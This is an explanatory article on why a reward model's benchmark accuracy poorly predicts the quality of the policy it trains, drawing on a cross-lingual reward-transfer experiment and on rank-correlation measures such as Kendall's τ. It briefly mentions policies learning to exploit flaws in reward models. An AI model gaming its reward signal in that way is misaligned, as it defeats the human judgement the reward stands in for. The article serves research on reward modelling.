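# Why a reward model's accuracy on its own task does not predict how well it aligns a policy

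## Reward models and the two tests of their quality

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which should reflect how good people would find the response. Developers use that number to improve the policy, which is the language model that writes the responses. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. It suits goals that are hard to express as a formula. For example, most people can pick the better of two summaries, even though few could write down what makes a summary good.

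Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy, the share of human judgements withheld from training that it predicts correctly. But their goal is a better policy, and an accurate reward model can produce a worse policy than a less accurate one.

### From base model to reward model

Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the procedure into three steps. The procedure starts with a base model, which has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model may continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy instead of answering. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the base model on example prompts with good responses, so that it assigns those responses a higher probability. The result is the SFT model, which answers questions in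 the expected form. The remaining steps start from this model, and researchers measure later gains against it.

Human annotators can make a pointwise judgement, rating one response on its own (this summary is good), or a pairwise judgement, comparing two responses to the same prompt (A is better than B). In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) used pointwise good-or-bad ratings of summaries and pairwise preferences between chat replies.

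The reward model usually starts as a copy of the SFT model. Developers add a small output layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the text into one number, the reward $r(x, y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$. With pointwise data, training is ordinary classification. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the reward into a probability that the response is good, and training raises this probability for responses annotators rated good and lowers it for the rest.

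Pairwise data need an extra assumption, because the annotator has only picked the better response, without rating either one. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It supposes that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Training then minimises the loss

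$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the response that the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one that lost.

Suppose a reward model gives response A a reward of 2.0 and response B a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts an 82% chance that a person prefers A. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the annotator chose B, the loss is −log 0.18, or about 1.70, and the gradient on the two rewards is about four and a half times as large as when the annotator chose A. Adding 10 to both rewards would not change the probability or the losses, because the difference would still be 1.5, so a reward is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

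### Best-of-n and policy-gradient training

The last step is reward optimisation. Its simplest method, best-of-n, leaves the policy unchanged. The SFT model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Wu and colleagues used n = 64. For some analyses they used only best-of-n, because reinforcement learning could have introduced its own effects into the results. But with best-of-n, the SFT model has to write 64 responses for each one the user gets, and that response can be no better than the best of the 64.

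Policy-gradient training changes the policy itself. In each round the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters so that responses with above-average rewards become more probable and responses with below-average rewards less so. The common algorithms are PPO (proximal policy optimisation), RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). They differ mainly in how they estimate the average and in how far they let a single update go. All of them can serve to maximise the same objective:

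$$\text{expected reward} \;-\; \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}\big)$$

Expected reward is the average reward that the policy, π, receives for its responses. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the SFT model. To estimate it, developers sample many responses from the policy, divide the probability that the policy gives each one by the probability that the SFT model gives it, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically and large when the policy often writes things that the SFT model would almost never write. The coefficient β sets how strongly the divergence is penalized. Developers include the penalty because the reward is only a stand-in for human judgement and because they want to keep the SFT model's abilities.

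To see how the reward and the KL penalty trade off, suppose the SFT model writes the earlier responses A and B equally often, for an expected reward of 1.25. A policy that writes A nine times in ten earns 1.85, and its KL divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. With β = 0.1, the value in Wu and colleagues' training runs, the penalty is 0.04, far less than the 0.6 gain in reward. Lambert also derives the exact policy that maximises the objective. It multiplies the SFT model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. This policy writes A 82% of the time if β is 1, and practically always if β is 0.1.

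Most recipes in 2026 have more stages than this. Many add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on code, so no learned reward model is needed. Reward models are still used for qualities that no program can check. Some recipes combine the two, as in the final round of training for DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, which used both verifiable rewards and preference-based reward models.

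### Testing the reward model and testing the policy

A developer choosing among reward models, whether their own or public ones, needs a way to compare them.

The in-task test repeats the reward model's training task on new judgements. For pairwise data, the reward model scores two responses to each prompt, and the tester counts how often the higher score goes to the response that a human annotator chose. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the task harder. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unused questions from real users. In most categories, each prompt comes with one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing would be right only 25% of the time. The responses come from a pool of 20 language models or from human writers. Since the texts and verdicts never change, testing another reward model only requires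 scoring the same texts.

In a downstream test, the tester uses the reward model for best-of-n sampling or policy-gradient training, has the resulting system respond to new prompts, and has a person or a large language model judge the responses. The usual measure is the win rate, which is how often the judge prefers the aligned policy's response to the SFT model's response to the same prompt. A win rate of 50% means no improvement. Language models tend to favour a response because of its position in the prompt, so Wu and colleagues showed each pair to one of their judges, Google's PaLM-2-L, in both orders and averaged the results. Some researchers use benchmark scores instead of a win rate. Malik and colleagues, for example, averaged their trained policies' results over nine tasks.

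All this has to happen again for every candidate reward model. Wu and colleagues used human judges for only some of their comparisons between languages, with 100 or 250 prompts for each, because of the expense. Best-of-n is the cheaper form of the test, since every reward model can rank one shared set of responses, whereas policy-gradient training needs a separate run each time. Malik and colleagues ran best-of-16 with 113 reward models and PPO with 17. (Cost may not be the only reason for the smaller number. They also left out reward models that cut text into tokens differently from the policy, which are awkward to use in PPO.)

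The tests also differ in whose writing the reward model scores. An in-task benchmark holds fixed text, mostly from other models. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that during policy-gradient training the reward model scores only what the current policy writes, so benchmark accuracy may mislead if the two kinds of text are very different. The policy's writing also changes during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) includes a toy version of the problem, in which a "response" is a point on a plane and the reward model is a neural network with four hidden units. At first the network ranked pairs of the policy's points accurately. As the policy moved, the network's accuracy on the new points fell quickly, and the true reward rose for a while and then declined. A network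 that small can't be expected to fit the whole plane, so the example shows how accuracy can fall during training, but not how fast it would fall in a language model.

### The assumption behind choosing by accuracy

People who choose a reward model by its accuracy assume that a more accurate reward model will produce a better policy. If this holds, ranking a set of reward models by accuracy should give the same order as ranking them by the quality of the policies they produce.

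Developers have decent reasons for relying on accuracy. The obvious one is that full experiments are expensive, and Malik and colleagues say a good benchmark should predict downstream performance so that people can skip them. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) add in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that measuring accuracy requires only preference labels, which annotators can supply, and not the true reward of each response, which nobody has. They describe accuracy as still the primary metric for reward models.

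There is also a sensible theoretical argument for judging reward models by accuracy. If a reward model orders responses as people would, then people should prefer a policy that earns more reward, and Razin and colleagues call accuracy a natural yardstick for that reason. In best-of-n, a reward model that always ranked the policy's responses exactly as people do would always pick the response they like best. Real reward models are far less accurate, and when one is right 75% of the time and another 72%, the argument does not establish which of them makes the more damaging mistakes.

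Most benchmarks evaluate reward models in isolation, as *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) notes, so they don't test whether a reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts the quality of the policy it produces. The paper uses the term "proxy gap" for the discrepancy between the two. A few benchmarks do address this gap. The August survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists one called PPE, which tests whether measurements on reward models predict the outcome of RLHF.

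Comparing a policy with the SFT model can show that a reward model improved it, but showing that more accurate reward models produce better policies requires comparing the results of different reward models. The second claim can be false even when every candidate beats the SFT model. In Wu and colleagues' 2024 experiment, which reused reward models across languages, all six candidates improved a Spanish summariser under best-of-n, with win rates from 59.2% to 66.1%. The Turkish reward model, the most accurate on judgements in its own language, reached 62.6%. Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings agree, so it can quantify such mismatches. A developer who had picked the Turkish model would have seen a clear improvement without learning that another reward model would have added 3.5 points more.

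*R-Align* (2026) reports a starker case. It compares Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B as generative reward models, which are language models that write out a verdict instead of returning only a number. The two had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. Each then supervised the training of the same policy, Qwen3-8B, under the same settings, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction-following, but the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Two reward models are too few to show how often this happens, but a developer could not have identified the failing run from the benchmark scores or the rising rewards.

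## The experiment: reward models trained in one language, used in another

In April 2024, Wu and colleagues made a larger comparison. They trained six reward models for summarisation and three for dialogue, and tried each one on policies in several languages. They wanted to know whether a developer with no Turkish ratings could improve a Turkish summariser using a reward model trained on, for example, English ratings. This would be useful because human judgements are expensive and scarce in most languages, and developers ideally collect new ones from time to time, since a policy can learn to exploit an old reward model. The source language is the language of the reward model's training data, and the target language is the language of the policy.

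What a reward model learns about good summaries in one language may apply in another, because a good English summary is usually still good after translation into Spanish, and because the reward models start from base models that have processed text in many languages. This reasoning is weaker for prompts that depend on culture, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

### Models and training data

For summarisation, the base model was mT5-XL, a multilingual Google model with 3.7 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it separately in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, on news articles and how-to guides with reference summaries. They then turned each of the six fine-tuned models into a reward model, using human ratings from the Seahorse dataset. Seahorse raters answer six questions about each summary, and the researchers used only the answers to the last, which covers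 the other five.

Next they paired every reward model with every SFT model, which gave 36 combinations, 30 of them across languages. They ran both best-of-64 and PPO on each. For example, the Turkish reward model scored German summaries although it had been trained only on ratings of Turkish ones.

The dialogue experiments used PaLM-2-XXS, a small version of Google's PaLM 2, and OpenAssistant, a public collection of chat transcripts with human preferences between replies. Most languages in OpenAssistant have little data, so the experiments covered only English, Spanish and Russian, which gives nine combinations. OpenAssistant's creators had found reinforcement learning ineffective on their data, and PPO did little here too, with win rates between 47.5% and 54.5%, so the useful dialogue results come from best-of-64.

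The amounts of training data were as follows:

| Language | Summaries for SFT | Summary ratings | Replies for SFT | Reply comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 261,587 | 8,389 | – | – |
| English | 428,748 | 14,031 | 8,898 | 22,076 |
| Spanish | 377,210 | 8,741 | 5,681 | 13,714 |
| Russian | 99,271 | 7,679 | 1,884 | 2,627 |
| Turkish | 30,324 | 7,855 | – | – |
| Vietnamese | 45,818 | 7,844 | – | – |

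English has the most data of every kind. The other five languages have similar numbers of summary ratings. In dialogue, the English reward model was trained on more than eight times as many comparisons as the Russian one.

### How far the judges agreed with people

Most of the results rely on judgments by PaLM-2-L, a much larger model than the policies. GPT-4 judged the same combinations on up to 1,000 prompts per dataset. Self-described native or advanced speakers judged policies in English and Spanish.

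People often disagree about which of two summaries is better. In Seahorse, two raters agree 63% of the time in English and 67% in Spanish. PaLM-2-L agreed with the human judges 65% of the time in English and 66% in Spanish, and GPT-4 agreed with them 69% and 62% of the time. In dialogue, PaLM-2-L agreed with the human judges 69% of the time in English and 62% in Spanish, and GPT-4 agreed with them 59% and 60% of the time. Earlier dialogue studies found that people agreed with each other 63% to 66% of the time. So either model agrees with human judges about as often as another person would.

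A judge like that is unreliable on a single pair of summaries. Over thousands of pairs, its random errors average out, but shared biases remain. The two models agreed with each other on 71% to 75% of pairs, more often than either usually agreed with people, so they may share some preferences that people don't.

To guide the choice of source language, the judges need to rank the reward models in the same order. When two reward models were compared on the same target language, PaLM-2-L and GPT-4 agreed 78% of the time on which had produced the better summariser. In dialogue they always agreed, but with three source and three target languages there were only nine such comparisons.

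### Win rates

These are the win rates, in per cent, for summarisation with best-of-64, as judged by PaLM-2-L. Rows are source languages and columns are target languages, and bold marks a reward model used in its own language.

| Reward model | German policy | English policy | Spanish policy | Russian policy | Turkish policy | Vietnamese policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | **52.3** | 50.8 | 63.0 | 66.7 | 63.0 | 60.4 |
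| English | 56.4 | **55.5** | 66.1 | 70.7 | 67.2 | 63.1 |
| Spanish | 51.9 | 51.2 | **62.4** | 66.0 | 64.4 | 57.5 |
| Russian | 48.1 | 46.5 | 59.2 | **63.6** | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| Turkish | 53.3 | 52.9 | 62.6 | 66.6 | **60.4** | 59.0 |
| Vietnamese | 46.5 | 48.2 | 60.0 | 65.6 | 62.1 | **58.0** |

For the entry in the English row and Turkish column, the Turkish SFT model wrote 64 summaries of each text and the English reward model picked one. PaLM-2-L preferred that pick to the SFT model's ordinary output 67.2% of the time, compared with 60.4% when the Turkish reward model picked.

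To choose a reward model for a given policy, one compares the six entries in that policy's column, which all share the same SFT model as writer and as baseline. Comparisons along a row are less informative about the reward model. For instance, every row has its highest figure in the Russian column, probably because the Russian SFT model had the most room to improve.

Transfer generally helped, with 26 of the 30 cross-language combinations having a win rate above 50%. The four exceptions were the Russian and Vietnamese reward models used on German and English policies. In 17 of the 30, the reward model from the other language did better than the one trained in the policy's own language. The average win rate was 58.8% across languages and 58.7% within a language, so ratings in the policy's own language gave no advantage on average. Wu and colleagues suspect that a policy can more easily exploit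 the flaws of a reward model in its own language.

The source language still mattered. The best and worst reward models in each column were 7 to 10 points apart. The English reward model came first in all six columns, and the Russian one came last in five, including the Russian column.

When GPT-4 judged the same policies, the results were similar overall. Of the 30 cross-language combinations, 28 scored above 50% and 16 scored higher than the target language's own reward model. But the order at the top was different. Averaged over the six policies, the Turkish reward model scored slightly higher than the English one with GPT-4 as the judge (62.4% against 61.9%), and four points lower with PaLM-2-L.

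Switching from best-of-64 to PPO changed the order of the reward models much more. With GPT-4 as the judge, the Vietnamese reward model had the lowest average of all six under best-of-64, but it was the best source for five of the six policies under PPO.

The human judges preferred the aligned summariser to the SFT model in every combination they saw, with win rates of 51.9% to 69.0% for best-of-64 and 58.7% to 66.2% for PPO. Under PPO, in both English and Spanish, four of the five reward models trained in another language beat the one trained in the target language. However, the margin of error for a win rate near 60% is about ±10 points with the 100 comparisons used for best-of-64 and about ±6 points with the 250 used for PPO. The results are enough to show that transfer helps, but the samples are too small to rank the source languages.

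In dialogue, all nine combinations beat the SFT model according to PaLM-2-L, with win rates from 52.5% to 65.0%. For each policy, the English reward model did best, then the Spanish, then the Russian. The amount of preference data follows the same order, so the dialogue results can't separate the effect of language from the effect of more data. With human judges, the Spanish reward model had a higher win rate than the English one for both the English policy (71.4% against 67.6%) and the Spanish policy (56.4% against 52.0%), again with only 100 comparisons each.

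### Translated data as an alternative

A developer without Turkish ratings could also machine-translate rated English texts and train a Turkish reward model on them. Wu and colleagues tried this with Google Translate for all 30 language pairs. The average win rate was 57.5%, compared with 58.8% when they used the source-language reward model directly.

The gap varies widely between language pairs. English ratings translated into Vietnamese gave 53.1%, ten points below the untranslated English reward model. German ratings translated into Turkish gave 66.1%, three points above the untranslated German one. The average gap is 1.3 points and comes from a single translation system, so it is weak evidence that translation gives worse policies. A better argument for direct transfer is that one reward model can serve every target language, whereas translation needs a new one for each.

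The researchers also trained one reward model on German and English ratings together. It came within a point of the English reward model in all six target languages. If that holds for other language pairs, a developer who can't tell which of two source languages is better could combine them.

Translation worked much worse for supervised fine-tuning. The researchers replaced the target language's example summaries with translated English ones, then applied best-of-64 with the English reward model. The output lost to the ordinary SFT model in all five other languages, with win rates from 14.4% to 47.1%. Part of the loss came from style differences, since each language had its own mix of news and how-to texts. The win rates in the table above therefore depend on good example summaries in the target language, even where the ratings came from another language.

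### Why this is a good test of accuracy

The experiment suits this question well, although it was not designed to test accuracy. The six summarisation reward models share a base model, a rating question and a training recipe, and differ mainly in the language of their data. A developer with no ratings in the target language has to choose among them. Each reward model has an accuracy score that the developer could look up beforehand and a set of win rates to check the choice against. A bad choice can lower the win rate by up to 10 points.

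Wu and colleagues found that in-language accuracy did not identify the best source languages. The PPO results show that no single score could have done so in every case. The Vietnamese reward model went from worst to best when the alignment method changed, although its accuracy stayed the same.

Six reward models are still a small sample. The 36 win rates don't make it much larger, because every column uses the same six models. A reward model that happened to turn out badly will do badly in most columns.

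The experiment is also limited to six languages that have plenty of text for pretraining, and all but Russian use the Latin alphabet. Wu and colleagues expect that the pattern could differ for languages with less data. The models are small and, as of 2026, old (mT5 dates from 2021 and PaLM 2 from 2023). The researchers did not tune the training settings for each language pair, because it would have cost too much, and they blame this for some PPO runs that failed with translated examples. The settings may also explain some of the smaller differences between sources under PPO.

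### Later studies of cross-language transfer

Later work mostly supports using English reward models in other languages. But the studies that trained policies usually compared English reward models only with ones trained in the target language, or made no comparison, and several other studies measured only the reward models' accuracy.

The closest follow-up, *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2024), compared reward models trained in English with ones trained in Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. On translated versions of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, English reward models with 3 billion parameters were 2.6 to 6.0 points more accurate than those trained in the target language. To test policies, the researchers had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write four responses to each of 10,000 prompts and used a reward model to pick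 the best and the worst. They then trained the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better response in each pair more probable relative to the worse one and does not use a reward model during training.

The English reward model gave better policies than the target-language one in Spanish, Italian and Korean. In Chinese, the policies were equally good, even though the English reward models were more accurate there too, by 2.8 or 4.6 points depending on the base model.

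This comparison favored English. All the preference data was originally in English, and the other reward models were trained on machine translations of it, whereas Seahorse has human ratings of summaries in each language. The English reward model also lost most of its lead in accuracy when Hong and colleagues used a base model with 7 billion parameters. On the Spanish test, the Spanish reward model then scored 81.0% and the English one 80.1%, while in Italian and Korean the English one led by less than a percentage point.

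*CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) used a much stronger reward model, again trained only on English preferences, to build DPO pairs for two policies. With an LLM as the judge, both policies beat their starting points in all seven main languages, with win rates of 53.8% to 58.4% for the larger policy and 55.5% to 66.3% for the smaller. The larger policy also improved in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh. Results were less favourable with a second judge, and the smaller policy's win rates were slightly below 50% in Danish and English. The study had no human judges and no reward models trained in the other languages, so it shows that an English reward model can help but not that English is the best choice.

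Another approach uses no separate reward model. In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) started from a Llama 3 model that had been trained with DPO on English preferences. They defined the reward for a response as the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after DPO to its probability before. Two rounds of training on pairs labelled with this reward improved the model's average win rate by 12.72% across English, Spanish, Russian, German and French.

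Their results give another reason to be careful with translation. When they scored non-English responses as written, next to an English version of the prompt, GPT-4o agreed with the reward on 61–69% of pairs. When they translated the responses into English first, agreement fell to 46–48%, no better than guessing.

Mathematics allows a cleaner test because answers can be checked without a judge. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling*, trained process reward models, which score each step of a solution. They used best-of-64 on solutions from three different models. Averaged over seven languages, selection by an English-only reward model gave correct answers on 43.1%, 43.6% and 54.9% of problems for the three models, compared with 42.5%, 43.3% and 55.1% for reward models trained in the same language as the problems. These results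 are nearly the same, as were the averages of 58.8% and 58.7% in the 2024 experiment. A reward model trained on all seven languages did as well or slightly better, with 43.1%, 44.8% and 55.6%.

This pattern does not hold for every kind of training. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained policies with verifiable rewards and found that training in the target language was generally best and that English was often not the best substitute. But *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) found that when a model is only given worked examples in its prompt, examples in the target language worked best in just 24% of cases.

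The studies that measured only accuracy are less encouraging about transfer. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) tested about two dozen reward models in 23 languages besides English. Average accuracy was 3% lower than in English for generative models and more than 8% lower for the other types. The researchers say it is unclear whether a high score on their benchmark leads to better multilingual policies, so these losses don't contradict the finding that English reward models can improve policies in other languages.

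For some languages, though, a reward model loses so much accuracy that transfer seems unlikely to help. In *RELIC*, Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a safety reward model score a safe and an unsafe reply to a request for help with hotwiring cars. In English and Hindi the safe reply scored higher. In Bodo, a language of north-eastern India, the unsafe reply scored higher, at −2.45 against −3.64, and over many such prompts the scores of safe and unsafe replies largely overlapped. Ghosal and colleagues did not train policies on these scores, but best-of-n with that reward model would have returned the unsafe reply.

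## How agreement between two rankings is measured

Wu and colleagues compared the ranking of reward models by accuracy with their ranking by win rate using Kendall's τ, which Maurice Kendall introduced in 1938. Several other common measures can give different results on the same data.

### Kendall's τ for the German summariser

Suppose a developer wants to improve the German summariser from the 2024 experiment and can choose any of the six reward models. The table gives each model's accuracy on 1,250 held-out ratings of German summaries and its win rate under best-of-64, as judged by PaLM-2-L.

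| Reward model | Accuracy (%) | Rank by accuracy | Win rate (%) | Rank by win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 71.0 | 1 | 52.3 | 3 |
| Spanish | 67.4 | 2 | 51.9 | 4 |
| Turkish | 66.8 | 3 | 53.3 | 2 |
| Russian | 66.5 | 4 | 48.1 | 5 |
| Vietnamese | 63.0 | 5 | 46.5 | 6 |
| English | 62.2 | 6 | 56.4 | 1 |

Six reward models form 15 pairs. A pair agrees if the more accurate of the two also has the higher win rate. German and Spanish agree, because German is ahead on both measures. English is the least accurate and has the highest win rate, so all five of its pairs disagree. Turkish also has a higher win rate than German and Spanish despite its lower accuracy, which makes seven disagreements and leaves eight agreements. Kendall's τ is the difference between these counts, divided by the number of pairs:

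$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreeing pairs} - \text{disagreeing pairs}}{n(n-1)/2} = \frac{8-7}{15} \approx 0.07$$

Identical rankings give a τ of 1, and exactly opposite rankings give −1. In *The Kendall Rank Correlation Coefficient*, Abdi (2007) interprets τ as the probability that the two rankings order a randomly picked pair the same way minus the probability that they order it differently. The share of pairs in the same order is therefore (1 + τ)/2. The more accurate of two reward models is better at aligning the German policy 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. The average τ over the six target languages was 0.1, which corresponds to 55% of pairs in the same order.

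Six items form 15 pairs, so with no ties, the numbers of agreeing and disagreeing pairs always differ by an odd number. τ therefore can't be zero, and the closest values it can take are 1/15 and −1/15. If a single pair changes from disagreement to agreement, τ rises by 2/15, or about 0.13.

In-task accuracy on pairwise data is also the share of pairs placed in the same order, so an accuracy of 75% corresponds to a τ of 0.5. But the items ranked in that data are responses, whereas those in the table are reward models. A reward model's ranking of responses can match people's fairly well even when accuracy is useless for ranking reward models.

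### Ties

A tied pair neither agrees nor disagrees. If the formula above simply skipped it, two identical rankings that both contained the same tie would get 14/15 instead of 1. The usual correction is τ-b, which the documentation of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, defines as

$$\tau_b = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+T)(P+Q+U)}}$$

P is the number of agreeing pairs, Q the number of disagreeing pairs, T the number tied only in the first ranking and U the number tied only in the second. A pair tied in both rankings doesn't count, so identical rankings get 1 even if they contain ties.

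If the Spanish and Turkish reward models had both had an accuracy of 67%, P would be 8, Q would be 6, T would be 1 and U would be 0, because the two rankings originally ordered that pair differently. τ-b would then be 2/√(15 × 14), or 0.14. If instead the German and Spanish reward models had tied on win rate, where they are only 0.4 points apart, P and Q would both be 7 and τ-b would be 0. Very small changes in the scores can double τ or reduce it to zero, though all of these values are low.

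### Spearman's ρ, Pearson's r and Chatterjee's ξ

Spearman's ρ measures how far each item moves between the rankings. With no ties, and with d as the difference between an item's two ranks,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

In the German example the squared differences add up to 36, and ρ is 1 − 216/210, or −0.03. English moves five places, which contributes 25 of the 36. Because the differences are squared, one badly misplaced item lowers ρ more than several slightly misplaced ones.

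Pearson's r uses the scores themselves. It is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It equals 1 when the paired scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. For the German policy, r is 0.01.

Whether to use scores or ranks depends on how much the gaps between scores matter. In τ, the 0.4-point gap between the German and Spanish win rates counts as much as the 9.9-point gap between English and Vietnamese. Machine translation researchers had this problem when they tested automatic metrics, which score translations without a human judge. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) recounts that the organisers of the field's annual competition first used ρ to compare metrics with human scores. Many translation systems were almost equally good, and ρ penalised metrics heavily for ordering them differently from the human scores,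 so the organisers switched to r in 2014.

Kendall's τ and Pearson's r are on different scales. If two quantities follow a joint normal distribution, the expected τ is (2/π) arcsin r, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Kendall coefficient of rank correlation*. An r of 0.8 then corresponds to a τ of 0.59, so a τ from one study can look weaker than an r from another even when the two relationships are equally strong.

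All three measures look for a relationship that goes in one direction. If win rates rose with accuracy up to some point and then fell, all three could be near zero although accuracy predicted the win rate perfectly. Chatterjee (2019), in *A new coefficient of correlation*, proposed ξ for such cases. It measures how close one quantity is to being a function of the other, whatever the shape of that function. To calculate it, sort the reward models by accuracy, write down their win-rate ranks in that order, and add up the jumps between neighbours. If J is the total, then

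$$\xi = 1 - \frac{3J}{n^2-1}$$

If accuracy determines the win rate, reward models with similar accuracy have similar win rates, so the jumps between consecutive win-rate ranks are small. Ordered from least to most accurate, the German candidates have win-rate ranks of 6, 1, 2, 5, 3 and 4, where 1 is the lowest win rate. The jumps add up to 12, which gives a ξ of −0.03.

With n items, the highest possible ξ is (n − 2)/(n + 1), so a perfect match between two rankings of six items scores only 0.57. The measure also depends on which quantity is the predictor. Chatterjee calculated it for 700 pairs of sweet peas that Francis Galton measured in 1875. It was about 0.11 for predicting the daughter plant's pea size from the mother's and 0.92 for predicting the mother's from the daughter's, probably because of a quirk in how Galton's data were recorded.

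### Measures of the top choice

A developer usually needs only one reward model, so the order of the others may not matter. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the downstream rank of the most accurate reward model. In the German example, that model is third by win rate, so the reciprocal rank is 1/3. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages this over several cases, such as target languages. The MRR would be 1 if the most accurate reward model always ranked first downstream, and about 0.41 if a developer picked one of six at random.

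Selection loss is the downstream performance lost by relying on the measure. Here it is 56.4 − 52.3, or 4.1 percentage points of win rate. A random pick would lose 5.0 points on average, so accuracy helps only a little.

The following made-up example shows how τ can be high even when it leads to a bad choice of reward model. Each of six reward models has the same accuracy in both scenarios, but the win rates differ.

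| Reward model | Accuracy (%) | Win rate, first scenario (%) | Win rate, second scenario (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 58 | 66 |
| B | 74 | 66 | 54 |
| C | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| D | 70 | 56 | 56 |
| E | 68 | 55 | 57 |
| F | 66 | 54 | 58 |

In the first scenario, only A and B are in the wrong order, so τ is 13/15, or 0.87, but a developer who picks A, the most accurate reward model, loses 8 points. In the second scenario, accuracy ranks B to F in reverse order, which brings τ down to −0.33, but a developer who picks A loses nothing.

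The two kinds of measure can also move in opposite directions in real experiments. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on preference data in which they had reversed different shares of the labels. They used each model in turn as the reference reward, the stand-in for true human preference, and tested how well the others' accuracy predicted the results of PPO. When they raised the KL penalty coefficient from 0 to 0.05, ρ rose from 0.48 to 0.67 while MRR fell from 0.52 to 0.40. Accuracy therefore predicted the overall order better but was less reliable for identifying the best reward model. They suggest that a moderate penalty makes PPO more stable, and so easier to predict, but also limits how much a policy can gain from the best reward model.

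### What six reward models can show

Two unrelated rankings will often agree to some extent by luck. With six items, the chances can be calculated exactly. With the accuracy ranking held fixed, the win rates have 720 possible orders, all equally likely if accuracy is irrelevant. One order matches the accuracy ranking completely. Five have a single disagreeing pair, because there are five ways to swap two neighbours. OEIS's *Triangle of Mahonian numbers T(n,k)*, an entry in an online catalogue of integer sequences, gives the remaining counts, starting with 14 orders with two disagreeing pairs, 29 with three and 49 with four.

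Half of the 720 orders give a τ of at least 1/15, so the German result is entirely ordinary for unrelated rankings. The standard deviation of τ under chance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}}$$

which is about 0.35 for six items. By the usual standard, a result counts as statistically significant if chance would produce one at least as high less than 5% of the time. Only 20 of the 720 orders have two disagreements or fewer, or 2.8%, and their τ is at least 11/15, or 0.73. Allowing a third disagreement raises the share to 6.8%, so a τ of 0.6 would not be enough. A two-sided test, which also counts strongly negative values, requires 13/15.

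A τ below 11/15 therefore doesn't show that accuracy is useless. According to SciPy's documentation, a test of this kind can provide evidence that a relationship exists, but never that none exists. Even if accuracy were a moderately good guide, with a true τ of 0.5, a sample of six reward models would usually give a τ below 11/15.

More reward models narrow the range. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites a recommendation by Perlitz and colleagues to use at least ten models when estimating how well two benchmarks agree. The study itself used fifteen, for which it gives the standard error of a rank correlation as about 0.27 when there is no true relationship. This is enough to tell strong agreement from little or none, but not to tell a correlation of 0.3 from one of 0.5. (The figure fits Spearman's ρ, which varies more than τ. For ρ with six items it would be 0.45.)

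Averaging τ over the six target languages in Wu and colleagues' results reduces the noise less than averaging six independent values would, because all six columns of win rates share the same six reward models. If the columns were independent, the standard deviation of the average τ under chance would fall from 0.35 to about 0.14. If their τ values had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, it would fall only to 0.27. That correlation is a guess, but with anything like it, an average τ of 0.1 is compatible with either no relationship or a moderate one, though it makes it unlikely that accuracy ranks these reward models almost perfectly.

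### Range restriction

Correlations also tend to be weaker among similar items, an effect known as range restriction. Suppose each extra point of accuracy adds half a point to the win rate, and other factors add variation with a standard deviation of 3 points. Among reward models whose accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, r would be 0.86. Among reward models with a standard deviation of 3 points, about the same as in the German example, r would be 0.45. Accuracy has the same effect on the win rate in both groups, but it varies less in the second, so other factors account for more of the differences in win rate.

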